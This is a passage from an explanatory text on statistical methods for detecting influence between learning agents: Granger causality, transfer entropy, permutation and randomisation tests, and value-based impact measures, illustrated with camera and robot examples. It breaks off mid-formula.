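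The experiment was easy in two other ways. First, the delay was always exactly five steps. If it had varied between three and seven, the influence would have been spread over five detectors and weaker in each. Second, the benches chose a new tool at random in every step. If a bench had kept the same tool for long periods, its setting would usually have been the same four, five and six steps earlier, so several detectors would have responded and the true delay would have been harder to identify.

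### Granger causality

Economists had faced a similar problem long before, because most economic quantities change slowly and react to one another. In *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, Granger (1969) proposed that one series causes another if past values of the first improve predictions of the second, even when the forecaster already uses all other available information. If each series causes the other, there is feedback. Granger also defined a causality lag, the shortest delay at which past values improve the prediction. In the smart factory, this lag would be five steps.

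Nobody can use all available information, so Granger restricted the definition to a chosen set of series and to linear predictions. The usual test, which *IV Co-Scientist* (2026) sets out, compares two regressions. Applied to an agent's reward r and a neighbour's setting c, they are:

rₜ = a₀ + a₁rₜ₋₁ + … + aₚrₜ₋ₚ + error

rₜ = b₀ + b₁rₜ₋₁ + … + bₚrₜ₋ₚ + g₁cₜ₋₁ + … + gₚcₜ₋ₚ + error

A Granger causality test compares two models of an agent's reward. The first predicts the reward from its own last p values, and the second also uses the neighbour's last p settings. If the second model's errors are significantly smaller, the neighbour's setting "Granger-causes" the reward.

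Granger's test differs from Rudolph's detectors mainly by accounting for the reward's own past. Suppose a workbench's reward (0 or 1) equals its previous reward with probability 0.9. A cleaning robot sweeps the floor in the step after each success, which has no effect on the bench. Rudolph's detector for a delay of 1 would compare the bench's present reward with the robot's last setting, which is a copy of the reward two steps ago. These agree 82% of the time, so the mutual information is 0.32 bits and the robot appears to influence the bench. Granger's test would find no influence, because once the bench's last reward is known, the robot's behaviour does not improve the prediction of the present one. This problem can arise when agents learn, but it could not arise in Rudolph's tests, where the neighbours chose at random.

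Conditioning on the past can also hide a real influence. Suppose camera 1 always watches door A while camera 2 alternates between doors A and B. Camera 1's rewards are then 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Camera 2 determines them all, but camera 1 can predict them perfectly from its own last reward, so adding camera 2's settings cannot improve the prediction. Granger acknowledged that if a series' own past predicts it exactly, no other series can count as a cause.

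The basic test also uses only past settings, so it would miss the influence between cameras that choose at random, where only the present setting matters. Granger separately defines "instantaneous causality", which includes the present value, but warns that slow recording can produce it artificially. For example, an influence that takes one step can appear to have no delay if the log contains only every second step. A third series that drives both of the others can also produce a false result.

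### Transfer entropy

Transfer entropy applies the same idea without assuming that the relationship is linear. In 2000, Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, objected that delayed mutual information cannot distinguish information that one system passes to another from information that both contain because of a common history or common inputs. The solution to the first of these problems was again to condition on the target's own past. With one step of history, the transfer entropy from a neighbour's setting to an agent's reward is

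T = Σ p(rₜ, rₜ₋₁, cₜ₋₁) × log₂( p(rₜ | rₜ₋₁, cₜ₋₁) / p(rₜ | rₜ₋₁) )

The sum runs over all combinations of the present reward, the last reward and the neighbour's last setting. The fraction compares the probability of the present reward given both past values with its probability given the last reward alone. The whole expression is a conditional mutual information, as *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems* (2008) points out. It is the same quantity as in the saw example, with the agent's last reward in place of its own setting.

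The transfer entropy from the cleaning robot's setting to the bench's reward is 0. In the other direction it is 0.47 bits, which correctly shows that the robot follows the bench.

According to *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025), the two methods are mathematically equivalent for linear processes with normally distributed noise. For other relationships, transfer entropy can find influences that a linear regression would miss. But it needs more data, since three reward levels over five steps of history already give 243 possible histories.

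Transfer entropy can also include a third series. *Measures of Causality in Complex Datasets with application to financial data* (2014) gives the conditional version, which adds the past of a third variable z to both sides of the comparison:

T(c → r | z) = H(rₜ | past r, past z) − H(rₜ | past r, past c, past z)

H is the remaining uncertainty, in bits. An agent can use a second partner's settings as z to look for influences that are both joint and delayed.

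Researchers now apply these methods to language models. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) uses Granger tests on the prices set by three competing language-model sellers, and *CASPIAN* (2026) uses conditional transfer entropy to estimate which language-model agents influence which others. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) introduces a version of transfer entropy for the meaning of text and a method for separating what speakers contribute individually from what they contribute only together.

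### What happens when the agents are still learning

Both methods normally assume that the series are stationary, but those produced by agents in training are not. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) tested how much this matters. They trained Q-learning agents in two games, a social dilemma and a coordination game, for 12,000 rounds, and measured transfer entropy between the actions of agents from separate runs. These agents had never interacted, so any influence the test reported was false. To decide whether a value was significant, they shuffled one agent's actions 200 times and compared the real value with those from the shuffled data. A sound test would raise a false alarm for about 5% of pairs.

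The shuffle test raised a false alarm for all 2,000 pairs in the social dilemma and for 99.95% in the coordination game. The agents explored less and less over the first 7,823 rounds, so all of them acted differently early and late in training. One agent's action therefore indicated how far training had progressed, which helped predict the other agent's action. Shuffling removed this information, so the value from the unshuffled data looked exceptional by comparison. Ignoring small values would not have solved the problem, because the false values were as large as some of those produced by real influences.

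Papadopoulos and Psannis compared several remedies. Using only the last 4,000 rounds, when exploration was constant, reduced false alarms to 3.05% in the social dilemma but only to 11.8% in the coordination game, where many agents' behaviour was still changing. Shuffling actions only within short blocks of training time worked better, with rates of 5.25% and 5.50%. This preserves the gradual trend in each shuffled series and removes only its step-by-step match with the other agent. The researchers also added artificial links of known strength to the social dilemma data. At one strength, block shuffling detected 82.5% of the links, while conditioning on training time detected 58%.

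Block shuffling's false alarm rate rose to 9.8% when the social dilemma had four learners instead of one. The method is also less sensitive to influences that change slowly, because shuffling within a block leaves most of a slow change intact.

Rudolph's notional agent could fail for the same reason. If it always chose at random while the real neighbours gradually explored less, even a neighbour with no influence could score higher than the notional agent. A notional agent for learning systems should therefore follow the same exploration schedule as the agents it stands in for.

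## Telling a real influence from a coincidence

Learning agents develop routines, and two routines can match by accident or because both agents respond to the same thing. One agent's rewards can then rise and fall with the other's settings even if neither affects the other.

### Routines that run in step

Rudolph gives a small example. Agent A earns 0.5 with setting 1 and 0.8 with setting 2, whatever anybody else does. Both A and another agent, B, switch between two settings in every step:

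| Step | A's setting | B's setting | A's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |

B has no influence on A, even though the correlation between B's setting and A's reward is 1 and their mutual information is at its maximum, 1 bit.

Conditioning on A's own setting removes the false result. A always earns 0.5 when it uses setting 1, so B's setting adds no information about A's reward. But this doesn't prove that B is harmless. If B's setting determined A's reward and A's own setting made no difference, the log would be identical and conditioning would again give 0. No statistic computed from the log can distinguish the two cases, because both agents used the same setting at every step. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) point out in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* that it is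 impossible in general to work out causes from data without further assumptions.

Rudolph proposes adding a little randomness. If B occasionally fails to switch, the agents fall out of step, and the log includes all four combinations of settings. But a few slips are not enough. If B misses one switch in ten at random, the agents stay in step or out of step for ten steps at a time on average, so a thousand steps provide only about as much evidence as 111 independent samples.

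Conditioning on A's own setting cannot remove the effect of a shared outside cause. Suppose camera 1 always points at the same street, which is busy half the time, and camera 1 earns a reward in 80% of busy steps and 20% of quiet ones. Camera 3 is far away, but its surroundings are busy at the same hours, and it has learned to zoom out whenever they are. Camera 3's zoom then has a correlation of 0.6 with camera 1's reward. Camera 1's setting never changes, so conditioning on it leaves the correlation at 0.6. Conditioning on how busy the streets are would reduce the correlation to 0, but this is possible only if somebody recorded how busy they were.

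Social scientists face the same difficulty when they study how people influence their friends. *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* (Taylor and Eckles, 2017) describes two sources of bias in studies that only observe people: friends tend to be alike, and the same outside events tend to affect them. The paper's solution is to run randomised experiments.

### Exploration as an experiment

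If camera 3 set its zoom at random, neither the busy hours nor camera 1's behaviour could affect the zoom. Any association between the zoom and camera 1's reward that persisted over many steps would have to come from the zoom's effect on that reward. This is why a simple correlation was enough in Rudolph's earlier tests.

Random choices by camera 1 would not have the same effect. Suppose it looks away from the street in half of all steps, at random, and earns nothing in those steps. Its reward still comes more often in busy hours, when camera 3 zooms out, so the correlation falls only from 0.6 to 0.35. In the example with A and B, random choices by either agent would help because the false link ran through A's own setting. The agent whose influence is being tested has to randomise to rule out outside causes as well.

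Learning agents already act at random some of the time. Under the ε-greedy rule, an exploring agent picks its action regardless of its situation or past rewards. Each exploratory step is therefore a small experiment on the neighbours, and it requires no extra steps because the agent needs to explore anyway. Rudolph considers using only these steps to measure influence, but with ε = 0.05 they make up only one step in twenty. Camera 1 also has to know which of camera 2's steps were random, so camera 2 would have to mark them in its messages.

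Exploration also makes a camera's angle only partly random, because the random action is relative to the camera's current angle. If camera 2 is pointing at 90 degrees, a random action can take it to 60 or 120 degrees or leave it at 90, so its new angle still depends mostly on where its routine had taken it before. A clean comparison would use only steps that start from the same position and differ in the random move.

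Seitzer and colleagues detect when a robot can affect an object by measuring the mutual information between the robot's action and the object's next state, given the current situation. They prove that if the action makes no difference under one policy that gives every action some chance, it makes no difference under any policy. This conclusion does not follow if the first policy never tries certain actions.

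An ε-greedy camera barely meets the condition. With ε = 0.1 and 27 actions, it may take a particular action in only one of every 270 visits to a state. With 72 states, it could need about 19,000 steps to try that action once in each state.

In a simulated task where a robot arm picks up an object, Seitzer and colleagues' measure ranked a moment with influence above a moment without it about 97% of the time. They trained the underlying model on all the robot's data, which risked a bias that using only random steps would have avoided, but produced better models in practice. Their method assumes that the whole state is visible, which is not true for a camera that sees only its own settings.

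### Detection while the cameras learn

Rudolph tested how much randomness the detection method needs in the second camera scenario, where objects pass on every side of cameras 1 and 2. In the first test, the cameras took only random actions. In the second, they used Q-learning, with ε starting at 1 and falling by 10% every 10,000 steps until it reached 0.05. Each measurement used the last 10,000 samples. As in the earlier camera tests, there were ten runs, and a measure had to rank camera 2's influence above that of the isolated camera 3.

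| Setting | Random actions only | Q-learning with falling ε |
|---|---|---|
| Pan | Reliable within 10,000 steps | Reliable while ε was above about 0.66, then correct in about 80% of runs for some measures |
| Tilt | Reliable within 600 steps | A smaller decline, and only at lower ε |
| Zoom | Reliable within 10,000 steps | Much more sensitive to ε, and unreliable |

Continuous mutual information was an exception. It ranked the pan correctly in every run, even at low ε, though it had been one of the weaker measures in the earlier tests.

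Rudolph and colleagues conclude that 66% random actions are enough for precise detection in this scenario. But ten runs are too few to establish such an exact limit, and the experiment changed two things at once, because the cameras had also been learning for longer as ε fell. A camera that has found a good position seldom leaves it, so its neighbour rarely sees what happens when that camera points elsewhere. The ranking doesn't show whether detection worsened because camera 2's real influence was harder to see or because camera 3 appeared to have one.

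Exploring this much greatly reduces the agents' reward. Suppose the two cameras that earn 1 for watching the same door have both learned to prefer door A. With ε = 0.05, they earn 0.95 per round on average. With ε = 0.66, they earn 0.56, hardly more than the 0.5 they would get by choosing at random.

Rudolph and colleagues suggest that agents that explore less should discard some of their greedy samples (from steps where the agent took the action it considered best) until random ones make up the required share. With ε = 0.1, 10,000 steps include about 1,000 random ones, so the agent can keep about 515 greedy samples and must discard the other 8,485. Collecting 10,000 usable samples therefore takes about 66,000 steps, or 132,000 with ε = 0.05, and the neighbours' policies may change considerably in that time.

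The cameras would lose less reward if only camera 2 randomised, in 5% of steps, and marked those steps for camera 1. If they otherwise always watched door A, they would still earn 0.975 per round. But camera 2 would have to experiment so that camera 1 could learn. Someone who owns both cameras can order the experiment, but a competitor has no reason to let its camera perform worse for somebody else's benefit.

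### Setting a threshold

Even with random settings, the measured dependence is rarely exactly zero, so an agent has to decide which values are too high to be chance. Rudolph's usual standard is the value measured for a notional agent. If a neighbour has no influence, the two values differ only by chance, and the neighbour's is higher about half the time. Of 90 neighbour settings without influence, about 45 would pass. More samples would not help, because both values would shrink together.

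To guard against such false detections, Rudolph requires the real value to exceed the notional one by some factor. With a factor of 2, a neighbour without influence still passes about 30% of the time if the agent uses Pearson correlation on a large sample. Reducing this to 5% would take a factor of 12.7, and the agent would then miss many real influences. The factor has to be this large because the notional agent's value is often very close to zero by chance, which makes almost any real value many times larger.

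Using more notional agents makes false alarms less likely. If the real neighbour has no influence and the agent compares it with 19 notional ones, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest value, so the neighbour ranks first only 5% of the time. Rudolph and colleagues mention that an agent could also calculate a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no influence. For their published tests, they report how often the real influence ranked higher, but not a false-alarm rate.

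A permutation test produces a p-value without any notional agents. The agent shuffles the neighbour's recorded settings into a random order, which breaks any connection with its own rewards, and calculates the dependence again. After m shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a value at least as high as the real one) / (1 + m)

The shuffled data contain each setting as often as the real data do, so the comparison is fair even if the neighbour uses some settings far more than others. A hypothetical agent that picks all settings equally often would be a poor match in that case.

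### Testing many neighbours at once

Six cameras with three settings each make 90 comparisons. If there were no influences, a 5% threshold would give 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 false alarms on average. If the comparisons were also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 99%.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons (0.05 / 90 ≈ 0.00056). This keeps the chance of one or more false alarms in the whole network to at most 5%. But the smallest p-value that m shuffles can produce is 1 / (1 + m), so the agent needs at least 1,799 shuffles per comparison to reach the threshold, or 161,910 calculations for all 90 comparisons.

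The agent can skip most of these calculations. With 1,799 shuffles, a setting passes only if every shuffled value is lower than the real one, so the agent can stop as soon as a shuffled value equals or exceeds the real one. For a setting without influence, this happens after about eight shuffles on average. Only settings that pass need all 1,799, so a slow measure such as distance correlation can be practical if few of the neighbours matter.

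The correction covers only a single round of testing. If the cameras repeated the test on new data every 10,000 steps, they would run 32 rounds in 320,000 steps. With a 5% risk in each round, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 81%. Whether this matters depends on how much harm a false alarm does. A looser threshold may be better for an agent that can easily drop a neighbour it added by mistake, because it misses fewer real influences.

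### How many samples a test needs

For Pearson correlation, the approximate number of independent samples needed to detect a correlation r is

N = ((1.96 + 0.84) / r)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real correlation of this size four times out of five. At the corrected threshold of 0.00056, 3.45 replaces the 1.96:

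| Correlation | Samples at the 5% level | Samples at the corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 87 | 205 |
| 0.1 | 780 | 1,840 |
| 0.05 | 3,140 | 7,380 |

Detecting a correlation of 0.1 therefore takes about 780 samples. If camera 2 marks a random step once every 20 steps, camera 1 will need about 15,600 steps to collect them. A test that finds nothing in the first 1,000 steps would have only 50 samples, so it would be only weak evidence against an influence of this size.

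Consecutive samples are often far from independent. Suppose that a neighbour's setting and an agent's reward each have a correlation of 0.9 with their own previous value but none with each other. Ten thousand steps then give only as much information as about 1,050 independent samples, and detecting a correlation of 0.1 takes about 7,400 steps instead of 780. An agent that treated the samples as independent and used the ordinary 5% threshold would raise a false alarm in more than half of all tests.

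Ordinary shuffling has the same flaw, because it makes slowly changing settings change rapidly. According to *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020), permutation tests are exact for independent, identically distributed observations, but problems can arise when observations are uncorrelated yet dependent.

One solution is to cut the record into blocks of consecutive steps and shuffle the blocks, leaving each one intact. If the correlation from one step to the next is 0.9, steps 50 apart are almost uncorrelated, so blocks of 100 steps are long enough. The agent needs at least seven blocks to reach a p-value of 0.00056, because six have only 720 possible orders, while seven have 5,040.

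Shuffling whole blocks preserves short-term patterns but not a gradual trend over the entire record, such as falling exploration. Papadopoulos and Psannis handled trends by shuffling single steps within each block instead. If an agent's data contain both short-term patterns and a trend, the agent can divide the record into long periods of roughly constant behaviour and shuffle whole blocks only within each period.

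If the agent knows exactly how its neighbour makes decisions, it can avoid these approximations. Nair and Janson (2023), in *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data*, developed exact tests for data from learning algorithms, whose actions depend on everything that happened before. The tests generate alternative sequences of actions and weight each based on how likely the algorithm was to produce it. This requires access to the algorithm and its action probabilities, which another company is unlikely to provide. The standard version also assumes that each outcome depends only on the present situation and action, which a delayed influence would violate.

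### Tests for interference between units

Statisticians study the same problem, which they call interference. It occurs when treating one unit (such as a person or a camera) affects the outcome of another. *Exact P-values for Network Interference* (Athey, Eckles and Imbens, 2015) describes a test that needs neither a model of how the influence works nor a large sample.

Suppose a company owns 20 cameras in ten pairs and installs new software on ten cameras at random. It wants to know whether a camera's reward depends on its partner's software. The classical randomisation test would redraw all 20 assignments and check whether the real result was unusual. But a camera's own software may also affect its reward, and nobody knows what reward it would have received with the other version.

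Athey and colleagues solve this by choosing some "focal" units, here one camera from each pair, without looking at the assignments or results. The company keeps the focal cameras' software assignments fixed and redraws only their partners'. If partners have no influence, the focal cameras would have earned the same in every redraw, so the company can compare the redraws without guessing any results. If five of the ten partners received the new software, there are 252 ways to choose those five. If the actual choice shows a larger gain for the focal cameras than any other choice, the p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004.

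Any choice of focal cameras gives a valid test, but some choices waste data. If both cameras in a pair are focal, the company cannot vary either one's software, so the pair contributes nothing to the test.

The method can also test how far an influence reaches, for example whether neighbours of neighbours affect an agent once the immediate neighbours' treatments are held fixed. In a camera network, this could test whether each camera can safely consider only its four nearest neighbours. *Randomization tests for model specification in causal inference under network interference*, a 2026 paper, goes further and tests whether a proposed mechanism for the influence is correct.

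*Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) explains the approach with a single focal unit, which corresponds to an agent testing its neighbours for influence. With only one unit to observe, the agent needs repeated observations over time, as in a "switchback" experiment, where a company applies a randomly chosen policy to a whole market in each block of time. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) tests for an effect by drawing new sequences of policies with the same random procedure as the original. With two cameras, camera 2 could hold a randomly chosen angle throughout each block while camera 1 records its own rewards.

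Long blocks leave few independent random assignments. Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, give the example of a ride-hailing company that tests two fares on 20,000 requests in blocks of 1,000. The company has 20,000 outcomes but only 20 random assignments. With short blocks, drivers may still be where they went under the previous fare. Liu and Zhong's test for an overall effect therefore leaves out the start of each stretch with a constant fare.

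They also test how long effects last by checking whether assignments from more than m steps ago still matter, starting with the smallest m and stopping at the first one for which they find no effect. Testing in this order keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% without a stricter threshold for each test. The procedure gives a minimum duration for the influence. Rudolph's bank of delay detectors, by contrast, makes a separate comparison for every delay.

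Another of their tests checks whether future assignments affect present outcomes, as when a rider declines a trip because the company has announced a lower fare for later. Agents could use the same check to find errors. If camera 1's reward depends on random settings that camera 2 has not yet chosen, there is probably a fault in the records or the randomisation.

### Evidence from a large network

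*Detecting Network Effects* (Saveski, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2017) describes a test for interference on LinkedIn. When LinkedIn changes how it ranks one user's feed, that user may respond to more posts, which changes what their contacts see. The researchers ran two experiments side by side, randomly assigning the new ranking to individual users in one and to whole clusters of connected users in the other. Without interference, both should give the same estimate of the ranking's effect, apart from chance.

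The researchers did this for two changes to the ranking, using 20% of all users for the first and 36% for the second. For the first change, the two designs showed no significant difference. For the second, the estimated effect was 0.21 with individual assignment and 0.54 with clusters, in rescaled units. This difference was significant only after the researchers reduced the noise by subtracting each user's earlier activity (p = 0.048, compared with 0.256 without this step).

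This is weak evidence. The two experiments, each analyzed with and without noise reduction, gave four p-values for the period after the changes, and a Bonferroni correction for four tests would require one below 0.0125. But the test could also have missed much of any real influence, because only about 21% of connections in the second experiment were between users in the same cluster. Even with the cluster design, most users still had many contacts outside the group that shared their ranking.

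The design makes no assumptions about how users influence each other or who is connected to whom, as Pouget-Abadie, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2017) show in the companion paper, *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms*, but assigning whole clusters makes the results less precise. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) warns that the extra noise can outweigh the reduction in bias, but still uses the side-by-side design by default. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) presents a test that companies can add to their existing systems when they gradually release a feature to more users. Such tests suit a company that has a large fleet of agents and wants to know whether the agents interfere with each other at all, but they don't identify which agent influences which.

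Agents that use the result of a first test to decide what to measure next also tend to overestimate weak influences, because these pass the test mainly when chance has exaggerated them. Suppose a neighbour's setting has a true correlation of 0.05 with an agent's reward, and the agent tests it with 780 samples. The agent will detect the correlation only about 29% of the time, and in those cases its estimate will average about 0.09.

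Yanagi (2026), in *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference*, developed follow-up tests that account for this kind of selection. The follow-up test compares the data only with alternative assignments that would have produced the same result in the first test for interference. For an agent that is still running, it is simpler to detect influences with one set of data and estimate their size with the next.

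### When the other agent cannot be randomised

Many neighbours, such as an old traffic light on a fixed schedule or a competitor's server, will not randomise their actions on request. An agent can instead look for changes in their behaviour that had nothing to do with its own situation. A power cut or a software update scheduled long in advance may be almost as good as a random choice, provided it did not also affect the agent in some other way. However, each such event counts as only one observation, even if it lasts for thousands of steps.

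The agent can also condition on outside causes it can record, such as the time of day or the number of people in view. This removes the effects of only those causes that somebody thought to include. Randomising its own settings will break accidental synchrony but won't remove the effect of a busy street.

A real agent that is too far away to have any influence is a better baseline than a hypothetical one. In the busy street example, a hypothetical camera that zooms at random would have a correlation of about 0 with camera 1's reward, so camera 3's 0.6 would look like a strong influence. But if another distant camera that follows the same routine also has a correlation of 0.6, the shared cause becomes obvious, and a nearby camera would need a clearly higher value to count as an influence. This comparison works only if the distant camera responds to outside conditions in much the same way as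 the nearby one.

If none of these checks is possible, camera 1 can still use camera 3's zoom to predict when the street will be busy. But the prediction will fail as soon as camera 3 learns a different routine, and changing camera 3's zoom would not increase camera 1's reward.

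## Measuring influence on long-term reward with learned value functions

Rudolph's detectors compare a neighbour's setting with a single reward, received either immediately or after a fixed delay. This can be misleading when one choice affects many later rewards. Suppose robots A and B share a charger, and A's battery is nearly empty. If B leaves the charger free, A charges for one step, earning nothing, and then works for five steps, earning 1 in each. If B occupies the charger, A works for one more step, earning 1, and then stands still for five steps until a technician arrives. After these six steps, A is in the same situation either way.

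When B occupies the charger, A's immediate reward is 1 instead of 0, but its total reward over all six steps is 1 instead of 5. B therefore seems to help A if only the immediate reward is considered. Separate detectors for delays of 0 to 5 steps could find six associations, but A would still have to work out that one is a gain and five are losses, and add them up.

Action values include this sum. Let Q(s, a, b) be A's long-term reward if A takes action a and B takes action b in state s. If only b changes, the change in Q is the long-term effect of B's choice on A. In the charger example, this effect is 5 − 1 = 4.

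### Total and state impact

Pieroth, Fitch and Belzner (2024), in *Detecting Influence Structures in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turn this difference into a measure of influence. They subtract J, the agent's long-run average reward per step, from every reward instead of discounting later rewards. An action value is then the total amount by which the agent will earn more or less than its average after a given combination of actions. J cancels out when we subtract one action value from another, so the difference in the charger example is still 4.

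In each step, A looks up its action values for everything B could have done and takes the highest minus the lowest:

U(s, a) = max Q(s, a, b) − min Q(s, a, b)

Both the maximum and the minimum run over B's possible actions. If there are other agents, their actions stay as they were in that step. Pieroth and colleagues call the result an impact sample. The total impact of B on A is the average of these samples over the states and actions that actually occur:

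TI(B → A) = Σ d(s) × π(a | s) × U(s, a)

Here d(s) is the share of time that the agents spend in state s, and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in that state. The state impact is the same average for a single state. Suppose A's battery is nearly empty in one step out of ten, and the charger makes no difference to A the rest of the time. The total impact is then 0.4, while the state impact is 4 when the battery is nearly empty and 0 otherwise.

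The total impact is zero only if B's actions never change A's action values. The measure needs no separate conditioning, because the action values already depend on the state and on A's own action. In the two-man saw example, the right robot's setting and the left robot's reward have a mutual information of zero. But when the left robot pushes with the saw at the left end, or pulls with it at the right end, the right robot's setting determines whether the reward is 1 or 0, so the impact sample is 1. In the other two cases the saw cannot move, and the sample is 0. The total impact under random play is therefore 0.5. The measure is never negative, so it doesn't show whether B helps or hinders A, but A can look up which of B's actions gives the highest value.

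A can learn the action values with a method called SARSA, which resembles Q-learning but uses the actions that the agents actually take next instead of the best ones:

Q(s, a, b) ← Q(s, a, b) + α × (r − J + Q(s′, a′, b′) − Q(s, a, b))

After each step, A also updates its estimate ν of B's total impact, using a separate learning rate β:

ν ← (1 − β) × ν + β × U(s, a)

If ν is 0.4, β is 0.1 and the next impact sample is 1, the estimate rises to 0.46. To make these updates, A needs its own rewards, the state, and every agent's actions. It does not need the other agents' rewards, programs or action values, or a model of how the environment changes from one state to the next.

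### Guarantees and their conditions

Pieroth and colleagues prove that the estimate converges under several conditions. Every agent must have some chance of taking every action in every state. The agents must be able to get from any state to any other, without being locked into a fixed cycle. A's estimates of the action values must also converge. β must shrink over time, but slowly enough that later samples still count. In one experiment, β was 0.471 / t^0.726 at step t, so it fell from 0.47 to about 0.0006 over 10,000 steps.

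Even then, errors in the action values carry over to the estimate. If no action value is wrong by more than e, the estimated total impact is wrong by at most 2e, because the maximum and the minimum can each be off by e. If e is 0.1, an estimate of 0.3 would prove that B has an influence, but an estimate of 0.15 would not. The largest error is seldom known while an agent is operating, so the bound is more useful for understanding the method than for setting a threshold.

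Errors also tend to inflate the estimate of influence. Suppose B has no influence, but A's action values contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The gap between the highest and lowest estimated values will average about 0.11 if B has two actions, and about 0.4 if it has 27, like the simplified camera. A notional agent with the same number of actions would provide a fair baseline, though including its actions would make the table 27 times as large.

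The proofs also assume that every agent observes the whole state. Without this, a shared outside cause can distort the estimated impact just as it distorts a correlation. In the busy street example, the distant camera 3 zooms out in busy steps, and camera 1 earns a reward in 80% of those steps and 20% of quiet ones. If busy and quiet steps occur at random and camera 1's state doesn't include how busy the street is, its action values for camera 3's two zoom levels will differ by 0.6, giving camera 3 an estimated impact of 0.6 when its true impact is zero. Adding busyness to the state solves this only if camera 3 sometimes zooms in during busy steps, which is why it is important that every action has some chance of being taken.

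Pieroth and colleagues prove that small changes in the agents' policies cause only small changes in the total impact, so an estimate does not suddenly become worthless when a neighbour adjusts its behaviour slightly as the agents keep learning. They do not prove that the estimate converges while policies change, but they suggest that such a proof is possible if the policies change slowly enough.

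### Experiments in a random environment and a coin game

Pieroth and colleagues first tested the method in a randomly generated environment with five agents, five states and two actions per agent. Each agent's table had only 5 × 2⁵ = 160 action values, so the researchers could calculate the true impacts and compare them with the estimates. They repeated the experiment with 50 random seeds and varied how many of the 20 possible influences between agents were present.

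The error fell steadily in every case. The final error was highest when few agents influenced each other, because small errors in the action values make an impact of zero look positive. The error fell more slowly when the agents kept learning.

To make some agents independent of others, the researchers had to remove every effect of actions on the next state. The runs in which some agents were known to be independent therefore contained only immediate influences, which Rudolph's simpler method might also have found. With these runs, the researchers tested whether the estimates were accurate, but not whether action values can detect delayed influences, which is their main advantage.

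The second experiment used a coin game in which three agents move around a 10 × 10 grid. Each coin belongs to one agent, but any agent can collect it for a reward of 1. Agent 2 loses 2 when agent 1 takes one of its coins, and agent 3 loses 2 when either of the other agents takes one of its coins. Agent 1 is never penalized. The agents learned with PPO, and neural networks replaced the table of action values.

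The average estimates over ten runs matched these rules. Agent 1 had a high impact on all three agents. Agent 2 had a high impact on itself and agent 3 but very little on agent 1, and agent 3 had a high impact mainly on itself. Agent 3's true impact on the others is not zero, because it can block their way or take coins they would have collected.

Pieroth and colleagues compared the state impact in two positions. When each agent stood next to another agent's coin, the estimated impact of agent 1 on agent 2 and of agent 2 on agent 3 was high. When each stood next to its own coin, both estimates were much lower. These estimates varied more between runs, so the researchers compared only the two positions and did not interpret the numbers themselves.

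Nobody knows the exact impacts in the coin game, so this experiment shows only that the pattern is plausible. It also needed a lot of data. The researchers ran 10,000 copies of the game at once and so collected 10,000 experiences per time step, whereas a camera network in operation supplies only one.

### When agents settle into a routine

The box example shows another difference between total impact and mutual information. Robot A earns 1 if both robots push and 0 otherwise. There is only one state, so choices have no later effects and the difference between two action values is just the difference in reward. If A pushes, B's choice determines whether A earns 1 or 0, so the impact sample is 1. If A pulls, A earns 0 whatever B does, so the sample is 0. B's total impact on A is therefore 0.5 if A pushes half the time and 1 if A always pushes.

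| Behaviour | Mutual information between B's action and A's reward | Total impact of B on A |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose at random | 0.31 bits | 0.5 |
| A always pushes, B chooses at random | 1 bit | 1 |
| A always pushes, B pushes 95% of the time | 0.29 bits | 1 |
| Both always push | 0 bits | 1 |

In the last three rows, A depends on B to the same extent, because A would lose its reward if B pulled even once. The mutual information falls because B's behaviour varies less and less. If B pushes 95% of the time, A can be fairly sure of its reward without knowing what B did, and if B always pushes, A has no uncertainty left to reduce. Total impact doesn't fall, because it depends on what B could do, not on how often B does it.

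Pearson correlation instead stays at 1 as long as B sometimes pulls, because A's reward matches B's action exactly. Once B always pushes, it is undefined. If chance also affects whether the box moves, the correlation falls too as B pushes more often. Suppose the box is slippery and moves only 80% of the time when both robots push. With A always pushing, the correlation is 0.82 if B chooses at random and 0.41 if B pushes 95% of the time. The total impact is 0.8 in both cases.

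A correlation can therefore weaken or disappear once agents have settled on good actions, even though they depend on each other as much as before. Successful coordination makes this more likely, because agents that have found the best combination of actions have little reason to try others. In an experiment by Rudolph and colleagues, camera 1's state included camera 2's three settings from the start, so that camera 1 could learn to coordinate. Detection became less reliable as the cameras learned, much as it did for independent learners, and the maximal information coefficient and distance correlation performed especially badly.

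Total impact can also be unreliable for settled agents. To calculate the value of 1 in the last row of the table, A must have learned what happens when B pulls. A's table will contain the right value if B pulled often enough while the robots were still exploring, but if B has always pushed, the entry still has its arbitrary starting value and any impact calculated from it is meaningless. The entry can also go out of date. If somebody replaces the box with one that A can push alone, A will overestimate B's impact until B pulls again.

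It therefore makes sense to measure influences early, while the agents are still exploring, and to keep the results. If a later correlation is close to zero, an agent should still keep an influence it found earlier, at least until the neighbour has tried a different action.

### Value of interaction

Other researchers have measured influence mainly in order to reward agents for exerting it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, were looking for a way to help teams explore when rewards are rare. Their "value of interaction" compares agent 2's action value, given what agent 1 does, with the average of that value over everything agent 1 might have done. It has two parts. One is the effect on agent 2's immediate reward, and the other is the effect on its next state:

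(1 − p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) / p(s₂′ | s, a)) × V(s′)

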